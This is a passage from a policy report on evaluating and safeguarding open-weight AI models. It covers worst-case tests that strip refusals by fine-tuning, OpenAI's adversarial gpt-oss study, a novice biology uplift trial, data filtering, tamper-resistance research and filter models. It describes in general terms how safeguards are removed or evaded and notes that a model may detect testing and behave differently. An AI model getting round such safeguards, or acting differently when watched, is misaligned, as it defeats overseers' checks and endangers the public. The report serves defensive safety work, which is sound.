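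Suppose a small model and a large model each comply with 4% of harmful requests as released, and 94% after someone removes their safeguards.

| Illustration | Accuracy | Capability with safeguards | Capability without | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 55% | 2.2% | 51.7% | 49.5 points |
| Large model | 85% | 3.4% | 79.9% | 76.5 points |

The accuracy figures roughly match those of the smallest and largest Llama 3 models on biology questions, and the compliance figures fall within the range Dombrowski and colleagues found. As released, the two models look almost equally harmless. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, so the larger model already had the extra knowledge, and its refusals had concealed it.

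The measure is crude. Guessing among four options gives about 25% accuracy, so a model that knew nothing and refused almost nothing would still score about 24%. A model may also know harmless facts about viruses but be unable to answer a harmful request correctly. A small gap can also mean that the model had hardly any safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's test, so its gap would be close to zero however capable it was. Developers who exchange results should therefore report both capability figures as well as the difference.

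FAR.AI's software for these measurements is public, but on a server with eight high-end chips it can remove safeguards only from models of up to about 300 billion parameters. Kimi K3 has more than nine times as many parameters. Casper and colleagues note that tampering tests need a lot of computing power, and they call for infrastructure that could evaluate models in large numbers. A shared facility would help smaller open-weight developers most, since they have the fewest chips to spare.

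### Marginal risk

A worst-case evaluation shows how dangerous a model could become. Developers who publish weights usually also want to know how much danger the release would add. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines this marginal risk as the extent to which releasing an open-weight model would raise or lower a risk compared with existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies.

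Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 would-be attackers could complete some dangerous step with the tools they already have, and that 54 could do so with a new model. The absolute risk is 54 in 1,000 and the marginal risk is 4 in 1,000. If each of the next four releases adds another 4, all five developers can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the number who could complete the step has risen 40%, from 50 to 70.

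Marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to that of existing models, depends on what a developer knows about other companies' models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the Beam model's chemical-weapons risk as "Limited", partly because its chemical knowledge is comparable to that of other open-weight models. Such a judgement depends on how well those other models were tested. If their developers ran no worst-case evaluations, or kept the results private, the baseline is too low and a new model appears to add more risk than it does.

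### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the most detailed public example of a worst-case evaluation, which it had carried out before releasing gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with strong technical skills, access to specialist data and a computing budget of more than a million dollars. This adversary could retrain gpt-oss extensively but not build such a model from scratch.

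The researchers then acted as the adversary, using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained one version to refuse almost no requests, without making it less capable. They gave other versions extra training in biology or cybersecurity, along with suitable tools. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they judged gpt-oss to be far from dangerous in that area.

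The comparison included three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, and one closed model, OpenAI's o3. The biology tests used a helpful-only version of o3. OpenAI had already placed o3 below the "High" risk level in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

On the biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge (unwritten laboratory know-how) and did worse than o3 on everything else. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, but on most tests an existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four further tests, on which the modified model averaged about the same as o3 and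 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

The extra cyber training made little difference. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as managing time badly, using tools clumsily and giving up too soon. In mid-2025, no model, including o3, completed any of the five simulated networks without help. Kimi K3 has since completed AISI's 32-step range, although the two sets of networks differ.

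Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They also warned that a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level of capability without any single large step, and said developers should weigh absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

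Wallace and colleagues' evidence on marginal risk is weaker than their evidence on absolute capability. They did not retrain the other open-weight models, so they probably underestimated what an adversary could do with Kimi K2 or DeepSeek R1 and overstated the lead of gpt-oss. Their comparison with o3, however, understates how much an open release changed. They used a helpful-only version of o3 as an upper limit on what attackers might achieve with jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. That is a fair upper limit, but nobody outside OpenAI could use this version, so a real attacker's alternative was o3 with safeguards.

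Several outside groups reviewed the method, including METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to METR (2025), it worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its published account. OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. It adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. Across all reviewers, it acted on 11 of 22, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). As a result, OpenAI added training data on errors in laboratory procedures and a new test of the same skill that was not available online. It declined to rerun every test with better scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it plan and retry.

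OpenAI published its assumptions about the adversary, the general types of training data, the tests, the scores and the study's weaknesses. It withheld the modified weights and the details of the training, which would have helped attackers. It also withheld the scores at which a model would count as High. METR asked for these thresholds and asked again after publication. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not how close either model was to the High threshold. Moonshot could copy the study's design, but it would not know what score should lead it to withhold a release.

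### A trial with real novices

Benchmarks like these measure what a model knows. Testing whether a beginner can turn that knowledge into laboratory work takes far more effort. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked without guidance on tasks that stand in for the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials chosen to be safe. They attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of more than 22,000 hours of supervised laboratory time.

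The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI access (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

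The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few participants succeeded in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A very large effect for novices in mid-2025 is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

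The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) funded the trial with Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The FMF and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. Every model in the trial was an API-served model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with its safety filters off. The trial therefore tested what the models could do more than how well any company's filters worked, and capability is what an open-weight developer needs to know about. Developers that did not fund the trial, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, can still read the paper, the analysis plan and the code.

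The trial's results should be interpreted carefully because it included no open-weight models and no models fine-tuned for biology. Hong and colleagues say that it may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case. It is also becoming out of date. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, a model released in December 2025, after the trial had ended. Repeating the trial with current models would help every developer, but no company has much reason to pay for it alone, so joint funding is an obvious answer.

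### What developers can exchange

A full description of an evaluation begins with its threat model. Wallace and colleagues' million-dollar adversary and Hong and colleagues' unaided novice lead to very different tests, and another developer needs to know which one a result is about. The description then gives the protocol, the instructions for running the test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), for example, sets out a two-day trial for non-specialists, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The trial compares attack plans written with a model against plans written without one. It also gives some participants a model on the second day to see whether they improve the plans they wrote unaided on the first. Any developer could follow the same steps with its own model and precautions.

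Graders are the rules, people or programs that mark the answers. Two companies' results are comparable only if both use the same graders, as with counts of jailbreaks. Human baselines, the scores of people on the same test, show whether a model's score is high. They are expensive because experts have to sit the test, but a company can publish a baseline without giving away the questions. The company must also explain how it calculated the baseline. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, the answers that experts most often chose were right 80% of the time, while an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%. According to OpenAI, every model scored above 63% and none scored above 80%, so the models could accurately be described as better or worse than experts, depending on the baseline used.

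Test questions are more useful to another developer than a description of them, but they lose their value if they leak, because a model trained on the answers will score well without having the skill. This happens even when nobody intends to inflate the score. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a public test that FAR.AI's toolkit uses to measure accuracy. For a model trained this way, the toolkit would partly measure memorization. To avoid this problem, OpenAI built its newest biology test from laboratory procedures that cannot be found online.

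Private test questions are easier to protect when the model is open-weight, because testers can run the model on their own machines. Testing an API-served model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so a competitor running the test would have to trust that developer not to keep the questions or train on them. An independent tester could hold the questions, run them on each company's model and return only the scores.

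Scores are the easiest evaluation results to share but the hardest to compare. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), the same model can get different scores depending on how testers draw out the behaviour, score it and sample the answers, and on which threat they assume. In OpenAI's biology comparisons, for instance, gpt-oss and o3 could browse the web on tests where the other open-weight models could not.

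*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) shows how much a limit on messages can affect a model's benchmark score. It reports tests of 19 open-weight and 7 closed models on a cybersecurity benchmark, all with the same software, scorer and judges. Normally, a model that reaches the benchmark's message limit scores zero on the whole task, even if it has already passed some stages. A low score could therefore mean that the model lacked the skill or that it used too many messages. When the models were allowed enough messages to finish, the two best open-weight models did at least as well as the two best closed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have avoided some of these difficulties by testing each other's models directly, but most developers can only compare published figures.

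Failed attempts to draw out a dangerous ability need even more context to interpret. Suppose a test succeeds on 90% of models that have the ability and wrongly reports success on 10% of those that lack it. A negative result is then nine times as likely from a model without the ability as from one with it (90% against 10%). If the test succeeds on only half of the models that have the ability, the ratio falls to 1.8, and a negative result is much weaker evidence. To find the success rate, testers need a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the ability. Open-weight models are well suited to this because every laboratory can run the same weights. They are an imperfect control if the model under test detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

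Public reports leave out much of this context. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard called STREAM. Each report contained some useful details that the other two lacked, so each developer left out some information that a competitor felt able to publish.

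### Deciding who sees what

Some details are missing for good reason, particularly in biology, where a realistic test question can point an attacker towards a promising method. FAR.AI published more than 1,000 harmful requests with its toolkit but withheld the answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, sets out three tiers for deciding what to share. Tier 1 information can go to the public, and Tier 2 only to trusted networks, which may include governments, researchers and other developers. Tier 3 stays with those directly responsible for protecting the model, such as its developer or, where appropriate, a government agency.

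| Part of an evaluation | What another developer could do with it | FMF tier |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Decide which attackers to test for | 2 if fully specified |
| Protocol | Repeat the test | 1 in outline, 2 in depth |
| Grading and analysis | Score its own model in the same way | 1, or 2 if it describes skills useful for misuse |
| Human baselines | Judge whether a score is high | 1 |
| Test questions | Run the test itself | 1 for safe examples, usually 3 for private sets |
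| Scores | Compare models | 1 for main results, 2 for detailed analysis |
| Fine-tuning and scaffolding | Repeat a worst-case evaluation | 2 |
| Specific vulnerabilities | Check for the same weakness | 3 until fixed, or for a set time such as 12 months |

If a company fine-tuned its forthcoming open-weight model for virology and found that the model stayed below its danger threshold, under the scheme it would publish the research question, the general method, a harmless sample question, the main scores and the study's limitations. It would also tell trusted developers what kind of attacker it had in mind and how it had modified the model. It would normally keep the training data and the full question set private, though the FMF says developers might share private test sets through a trusted network.

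Many of these placements depend on the result. If the same test showed that the model had crossed the threshold, the company might publish little more than the overall risk level. Other developers would then need the details most, because their own next models might cross it too. Their access would depend on belonging to a trusted network, and the FMF gives no criteria for membership. An open-weight developer outside these networks would have to work from the public tier, which leaves out the methods it needs most for a worst-case evaluation. The experts the FMF consulted disagreed about whether to publish those methods, and many wanted to. A reasonable compromise, which the FMF also mentions, is to publish the general approach and how much effort the modification took.

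The scheme may also be too cautious about human trials. It recommends that the detailed methods of uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people, stay private or within trusted networks. Less than a year later, Hong and colleagues published the methods of their own study in considerable detail, with FMF funding and after an advisory board authorised publication. They could do so largely because their tasks used harmless materials and stopped well short of a complete weapon project. Researchers can share far more of a test if they design it around safe substitutes from the start than if they redact a dangerous one afterwards.

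Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts think a developer should disclose more when it claims that a model cannot do something dangerous, because outsiders need to check the claim and there should be less hazardous detail to hide. OpenAI made this kind of claim about gpt-oss, so by this standard it should have published the thresholds that METR asked for, or at least shown them to its reviewers. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes an emerging industry consensus on a core biosafety threshold. If companies also agreed on which scores count as crossing it, a developer that had never seen OpenAI's private tests could still understand what their results meant for its own release.

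## Safeguards that can and cannot be passed on

If tests show that a model is too dangerous to release as it stands, its developer can cancel the release or strengthen the safeguards. Another company may already have built a suitable safeguard, and copying it could save months of work. How much the copy helps depends largely on where the safeguard acts.

### Where safeguards act

A developer can first remove documents from the training data that would teach the model something dangerous. It can then train the model's behaviour, most often by teaching it to refuse harmful requests. Whoever runs the model as a service can filter its inputs and outputs, check who holds an account and monitor use for signs of abuse. A developer can also release a model in stages, giving a small group access before everyone else.

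| Safeguard | What a developer would hand over | On an API-served model | On an open-weight model | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Method, keyword list, classifier, code | Works | Works in every copy | Prompts or search tools that supply the missing information; further training |
| Refusal training | Written rules, example requests and answers | Works, with other layers behind it | Works for ordinary users | Jailbreaks; further training |
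| Tamper-resistant training | Code, defended weights, test results | Useful if someone steals the weights or customers can fine-tune | Designed for this case | Full-strength tampering; may reduce general ability |
| Filters around the model | Filter model, policy, threshold, error rates | Works on every request | Works if the operator runs it | An operator who leaves it out; disguised requests |
| Account checks | Criteria and procedures | Works | Works at hosts | Anyone can download the weights |
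| Monitoring | Detection rules, signs of abuse | Works | Works at hosts | Private machines |
| Staged release | Stages and conditions for moving on | Works, and the developer can go back | Works until the weights are public | The last stage is irreversible |

Casper and colleagues exclude output filters from their list of safeguards distinctly relevant to open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can switch the filters off. Of the safeguards on the list, data filtering has the best record, and developers of both API-served and open-weight models can use it.

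### Filtering the training data

Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Later training can teach the model not to use some of that knowledge but usually leaves it in the weights, where further training can recover it. Data filtering removes documents containing that knowledge before pretraining starts, which leaves less for further training to recover.

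The most thorough public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team, mainly from UK AISI and the research group EleutherAI, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The data filters targeted expert-level biology that is fairly harmless in itself but overlaps with knowledge useful for weapons.

The filtering begins with a keyword search. The team used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the target topics, then searched the training data for them. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, can then score the rest, and the developer removes those that score above a set threshold. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips. The classifier used less than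 1% as much computing power as training the model did.

The team filtered the main training data with the keyword search alone and discarded every document it caught, or 8.4% of the total. For the final phase of training, it tested the keyword search alone, which removed 9.4% of documents, and the search combined with the classifier, which removed 5%. Another developer could therefore choose between a crude filter that needs no classifier and a more selective one that keeps more of the ordinary biology text.

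The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but they scored near chance on the biology questions when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues added this version of the biology test because multiple-choice tests can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. A model can score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer.

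The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on relevant text. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not undo filtering either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. This matters for open-weight developers because many honest users fine-tune a model for their own work and could weaken its safeguards by accident.

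Ten thousand steps cost little, however. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter would take less than $100 of computing time for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues also thought computing power would be a weak barrier and good text would be harder to get. The WMDP datasets and tests, which cover comparatively harmless material, cost more than $200,000 to make. The removed documents are therefore the most sensitive product of a data filter. O'Brien and colleagues withheld those documents but released their code and models, a sensible practice for other developers to copy.

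#### When the prompt supplies the information

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put them to filtered models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The models answered well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of defences withstood both supplied text and further training.

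How much this weakness matters depends on what the model adds to a search. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the information directly, so the model may offer little extra help. But human experts search their own field better than novices do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would still be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one, even with web access. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. The question becomes more important as models do more of their own research.

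The same weakness can be useful to an API developer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest serving a filtered model to everyone and connecting it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. An open-weight developer could publish the same model but could not control which databases people connect to it.

#### Knowledge and behaviour

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. *Safety Pretraining* describes a broader approach in which developers filter unsafe web pages, rewrite some of them in a safer context and add examples of refusals to the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project and found that they weren't consistently more resistant to fine-tuning. They suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on any particular fact. The *International AI Safety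 Report 2026* also finds filtering more effective for broad knowledge domains than for narrower behaviours.

Filtering may be especially difficult for cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge. A developer that receives a good biology filter should not assume that the same method will produce a good cybersecurity filter.

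O'Brien and colleagues also reported a method that failed. They added deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping that the model would learn wrong answers, but this often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous-knowledge test. Negative results like this are among the easiest things for developers to share, since they contain little that an attacker could use and can save another company from repeating an expensive experiment.

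### Anthropic's study and the effect of scale

In the same month, August 2025, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported an experiment at Anthropic. They trained pairs of models from scratch, with and without documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%:

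(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering reduced the score above chance by about a third. Reporting this drop as 33% or as 2.9 percentage points is correct, but the two figures give very different impressions. Another developer needs the raw scores, which also show that the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with.

Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on their tests of useful abilities at that setting. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge and listed this as future work. Anthropic can keep its weights private and put filters in front of the model, so the omission matters less to Anthropic than it would to Moonshot or Z.AI. An open-weight developer would need to combine Anthropic's work on classifiers with tampering tests like those of O'Brien and colleagues.

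A company that borrows a classifier should test it on its own data before relying on the published score. Anthropic had no labelled documents, so it generated harmful and harmless examples with its own models and compared six ways of telling them apart. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked best, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of flagged documents that are harmful with the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to scan all the training data. When the researchers added the prompted classifier as a second check, however, the resulting filter slightly increased the trained model's score on the weapons questions instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differed too much from the generated ones.

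Neither study shows what filtering would do to a frontier model. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Smaller experiments suggest that the effect of filtering grows with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents. A token filter can, for example, remove one phrase about disease from an article about water-saving farms and keep the rest.

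At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for the document-filtered model. Token filtering also made it easier to teach the model to refuse medical questions, which counts against the worry that a model must know a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. The document-filtered model learned to refuse medical questions less well, and it refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones.

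Maiwald and colleagues are less encouraging in their October 2026 study, where they call filtering moderately effective but not durable. They removed viral proteins from the training data of protein sequence models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, and hardly changed performance on other proteins. Restoring the lost performance also cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest, assuming access to the removed data. Protein sequences are available in public databases, so scarce data is a much weaker barrier to restoring performance here than it might be for expert text on weapons.

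Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering proved ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. The reason is hard to establish, partly because model documentation often omits how much data a company filtered and how much computing power it used. O'Brien and colleagues similarly found that none of the frontier developers that mentioned filtering in 2025 explained precisely what they had removed, how they had removed it, how much they had removed and how they had judged success.

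That information would be more useful to other developers than another general statement that a company filters its data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* from November 2026 describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal information, and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. Data filtering is promising, but no public study has shown how well it protects a frontier model.

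#### What filtering costs

API developers and open-weight developers may reasonably filter training data to different degrees. Aggressive filtering can make a model less useful for legitimate biology. An API developer can keep the biological knowledge in the model and restrict who uses it, but an open-weight developer has no other safeguard as durable as filtering.

Maiwald and colleagues describe work on a related technique, which confines dangerous knowledge to a small group of parameters during training so that the developer can remove them before release. One training run can then produce a full model for trusted customers and a reduced model for everyone else. A mixed developer could serve the full model by API and publish the reduced one.

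Sharing filtered data also carries a political risk. *Position* (2026), a paper about how censors could use alignment methods, points out that filters can remove historical events or viewpoints as well as weapons knowledge. Filtered public datasets can shape the models of developers who don't know about the filtering. Anyone who shares such a dataset should say which categories they removed and why, even if they cannot publish the removed documents.

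### Training a model to resist tampering

Refusal training is easy to pass on because a developer can share its written rules and examples of requests with good answers, and another company can train on them whether it releases its model's weights or serves the model through an API. Beam's developers trained a separate model on safety data, then used it and a second, more capable model as teachers for the final one. With safety training kept separate, a company could in principle add another company's examples without rebuilding the rest of its training pipeline. But ordinary refusal training gives an open-weight model little protection from someone who can change its weights.

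Tamper-resistant training tries to make such changes less effective. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. They repeatedly simulate an attack on it, measure how much harmful ability the attack recovers, and adjust the original weights so that the next attack recovers less. Training balances two aims:

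minimise λ₁ × (harmful ability after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary ability)

The two λ values set how much weight each aim gets. Without the second term, the method, called TAR, could make the model safe by making it useless. The choice of harm measure also matters. Training the model to maximize the attacker's prediction error disrupted only the early part of the simulated attack, while training it towards maximum uncertainty worked throughout. TAR assumes that the attacker will use much less computing power than pretraining took, since anyone with that much could train an unsafe model of their own.

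Tamirisa and colleagues tested their defence, TAR, against up to 26 attacks and report that it resists hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Another version of their work claimed resistance to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) quote the 5,000-step claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, where they re-examine TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise, using the weights their developers released.

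Qi and colleagues reran the original evaluation of RepNoise with the same model, code and settings. The original test had presented the training examples in a fixed order, so it gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, ran the test five times and found that shuffling alone could make the defence fail. TAR also failed under some random variations. Other small changes to the test, such as rewording the evaluation prompt, could have a similar effect. The published results had made both defences look more durable than they were.

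Qi and colleagues compare good practice in testing safeguards with the certification of safes. A safe rated TL-15 should withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and the rating covers nothing more. A developer that passes on a tamper-resistant method should describe its limits just as precisely, including the attacks it tested, the number of repeated runs and the attacker's budget. Otherwise, the recipient may publish weights that it would have kept private if it had known how narrow the test was.

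By 2026, better tests had not revealed a reliable defence. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. It scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that left the model's general ability largely intact. Every model, including five with special defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the undefended model, but the model with TAR had an accuracy of about 18% on a general-knowledge test before any attack, against 45% for the undefended model.

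Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to models, and none withstood full-strength tampering. Some helped against a deliberately weakened attack. After careful tuning, one defence, Booster, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only to 0.41 on another. Such methods might protect against careless or very limited tampering, but they are a poor basis for releasing a model that would be dangerous in expert hands. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, although preliminary tests at 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. The study did not cover models with filtered training data.

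When customers fine-tune a model on an API developer's servers, the developer can also screen the training data, alter the fine-tuning process or repair the model afterwards. Hossain and colleagues note that these defences need central control, so they are of little use to an open-weight developer. An API company's experience with them could still help a host that offers fine-tuning of open-weight models.

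### Filter models

A filter model is a second AI model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned for this task. It receives a list of hazard categories together with a user's request or the main model's answer. It then labels the text safe or unsafe, and gives the hazard category for unsafe text. The surrounding software can then block the request, withhold the answer or send the case to a person.

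OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy written by the operator and a text to check, reasons about how the policy applies to the text, and returns a decision. A medical service could allow questions about poisoning that a children's game would block, and either could change its policy without retraining the model. But generating the reasoning takes time and computing power. A smaller classifier trained for one policy can be faster, so a busy service may use it first and send only doubtful cases to the reasoning model.

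Both filters have open weights, so any company can run them. They can protect an API-served model or an open-weight one, and they don't require access to the main model's weights. The recipient still has to adapt them to its own users. Suppose a host receives a million requests, 100 of which are seriously harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones will produce these results:

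| Illustration | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests would be harmful. If the host blocked every flagged request, it would refuse about 10,000 harmless requests to stop 95 harmful ones. A second check on flagged requests could reduce the number of harmless requests blocked. A higher threshold could too, but it would probably let more harmful requests through. A developer that shares a filter should therefore report its error rates and the kind of traffic used to measure them, because a threshold that suits a general chatbot may be wrong for a toxicology laboratory.

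A filter model protects operators who choose to use it, such as schools, hospitals and commercial hosts, but a hostile operator can leave it out. Casper and colleagues still consider filters very valuable to release alongside open-weight models. Many users do not want to cause harm, and a host can protect all its customers with one installation.

API developers can also help an open-weight developer by sharing a classifier to filter its training data. Chen and colleagues scanned Anthropic's training data with a small classifier of the same general type as those that screen requests. A classifier from an API service could similarly help Moonshot find dangerous documents before pretraining. Moonshot would need to test it on web pages and scientific papers, which look quite different from users' requests. But any knowledge the classifier kept out of the model would be missing from every copy,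 including those whose owners would never run a filter.

### Account checks, monitoring and staged release

An API developer could share its procedures for checking accounts without revealing its customers' identities. For example, it could tell the host of an open-weight model what evidence it accepts from a biology laboratory, which abilities it restricts and when it reviews an account again. The host could apply the same rules to its own service, but not to people who download the weights.

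Developers can also pass monitoring rules on to hosts. A rule might look for a sequence of requests that seem harmless separately but suspicious together. The host would have to adjust it for its own customers and for the amount of data it stores. Amazon, for example, keeps no prompts for Ergo, and such a host could use the rule only while a request is passing through its system.

Developers can sometimes learn where a copy of a model on a private machine came from, but not what its owner asks it. Casper and colleagues describe watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify a model, and methods for reconstructing a model's family tree from its weights. Some watermarks depend on the software that generates text, which users can switch off. Watermarks in the weights are harder to remove, but developers have to balance their durability against how noticeable they are. Publishing these methods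 would help hosts and researchers trace harmful variants, but it would not let anyone stop a copy from running.

After a staged release, such as Moonshot's release of Kimi K3, a company can share how long each stage lasted, what it watched for and which result would have stopped the release. Other developers would learn most if the company also reported which problems it found at each stage, because that would show whether it had waited long enough.

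More technical forms of partial release have serious limits. A developer can let users run most of a model and keep some layers on its own servers, so nobody can use the full model without connecting to them. Sending data back and forth slows the model down, and researchers don't yet know how easily attackers could reconstruct the hidden layers of a frontier model. A developer could instead tie a model to special hardware or encrypt it so that it works only on inputs the developer has prepared. According to Casper and colleagues, the hardware may be too costly for many developers, and current encryption frameworks handle only models with tens of millions of parameters. For now, ordinary API access is a more practical intermediate stage for a large model.

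### Does publishing a safeguard weaken it?

Publishing a safeguard lets attackers study it. An attacker with a copy of a filter model can test ways around it in private, without an account that the provider could close. A keyword list shows what its developer considered dangerous. If many companies relied on the same published filter, one way around it might work on all of them.

But secrecy also hides faults from people who could correct them. Qi and colleagues could show the weaknesses of TAR and RepNoise because the researchers who built them had released their models. If those researchers had kept everything private, another company might have trusted the reported results when deciding whether to publish weights. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that a rigorous science of open-weight safety requires openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights.

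Cryptographers try to design systems that remain secure even if an attacker knows everything except a secret key. Filter models fall well short of that standard because their protection depends partly on attackers having limited chances to practise. The objection to publication is therefore strongest for the filter an API developer uses in production. The company could publish a separate version for others to test and use, and share the production version only with selected testers and hosts. Attackers would still learn something from the public version, but outside researchers would also find faults, and the company could correct the production filter the same day.

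The objection is much weaker for data filtering. An attacker who knows how a developer filtered its data still has to find the missing information and either put it in the prompt or train the model on it. The developer can therefore publish its method, error rates and test results while keeping the removed documents private. For tamper-resistant training, releasing a defended version of a weak model lets outsiders test the defence without making a dangerous model available. If the defence fails, the developer can still keep its stronger model's weights private.

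## Records of real misuse and of incidents

Developers decide what a filter should block partly by guessing what attackers will ask for. API developers can check their guesses against usage records. These records are also the source of threat intelligence, which is information about who is misusing models, how they do it, and how others can recognise them. Several API developers publish some of what they find. Open-weight developers have far less to publish because most of the evidence is on other people's machines.

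### How usage records become threat intelligence

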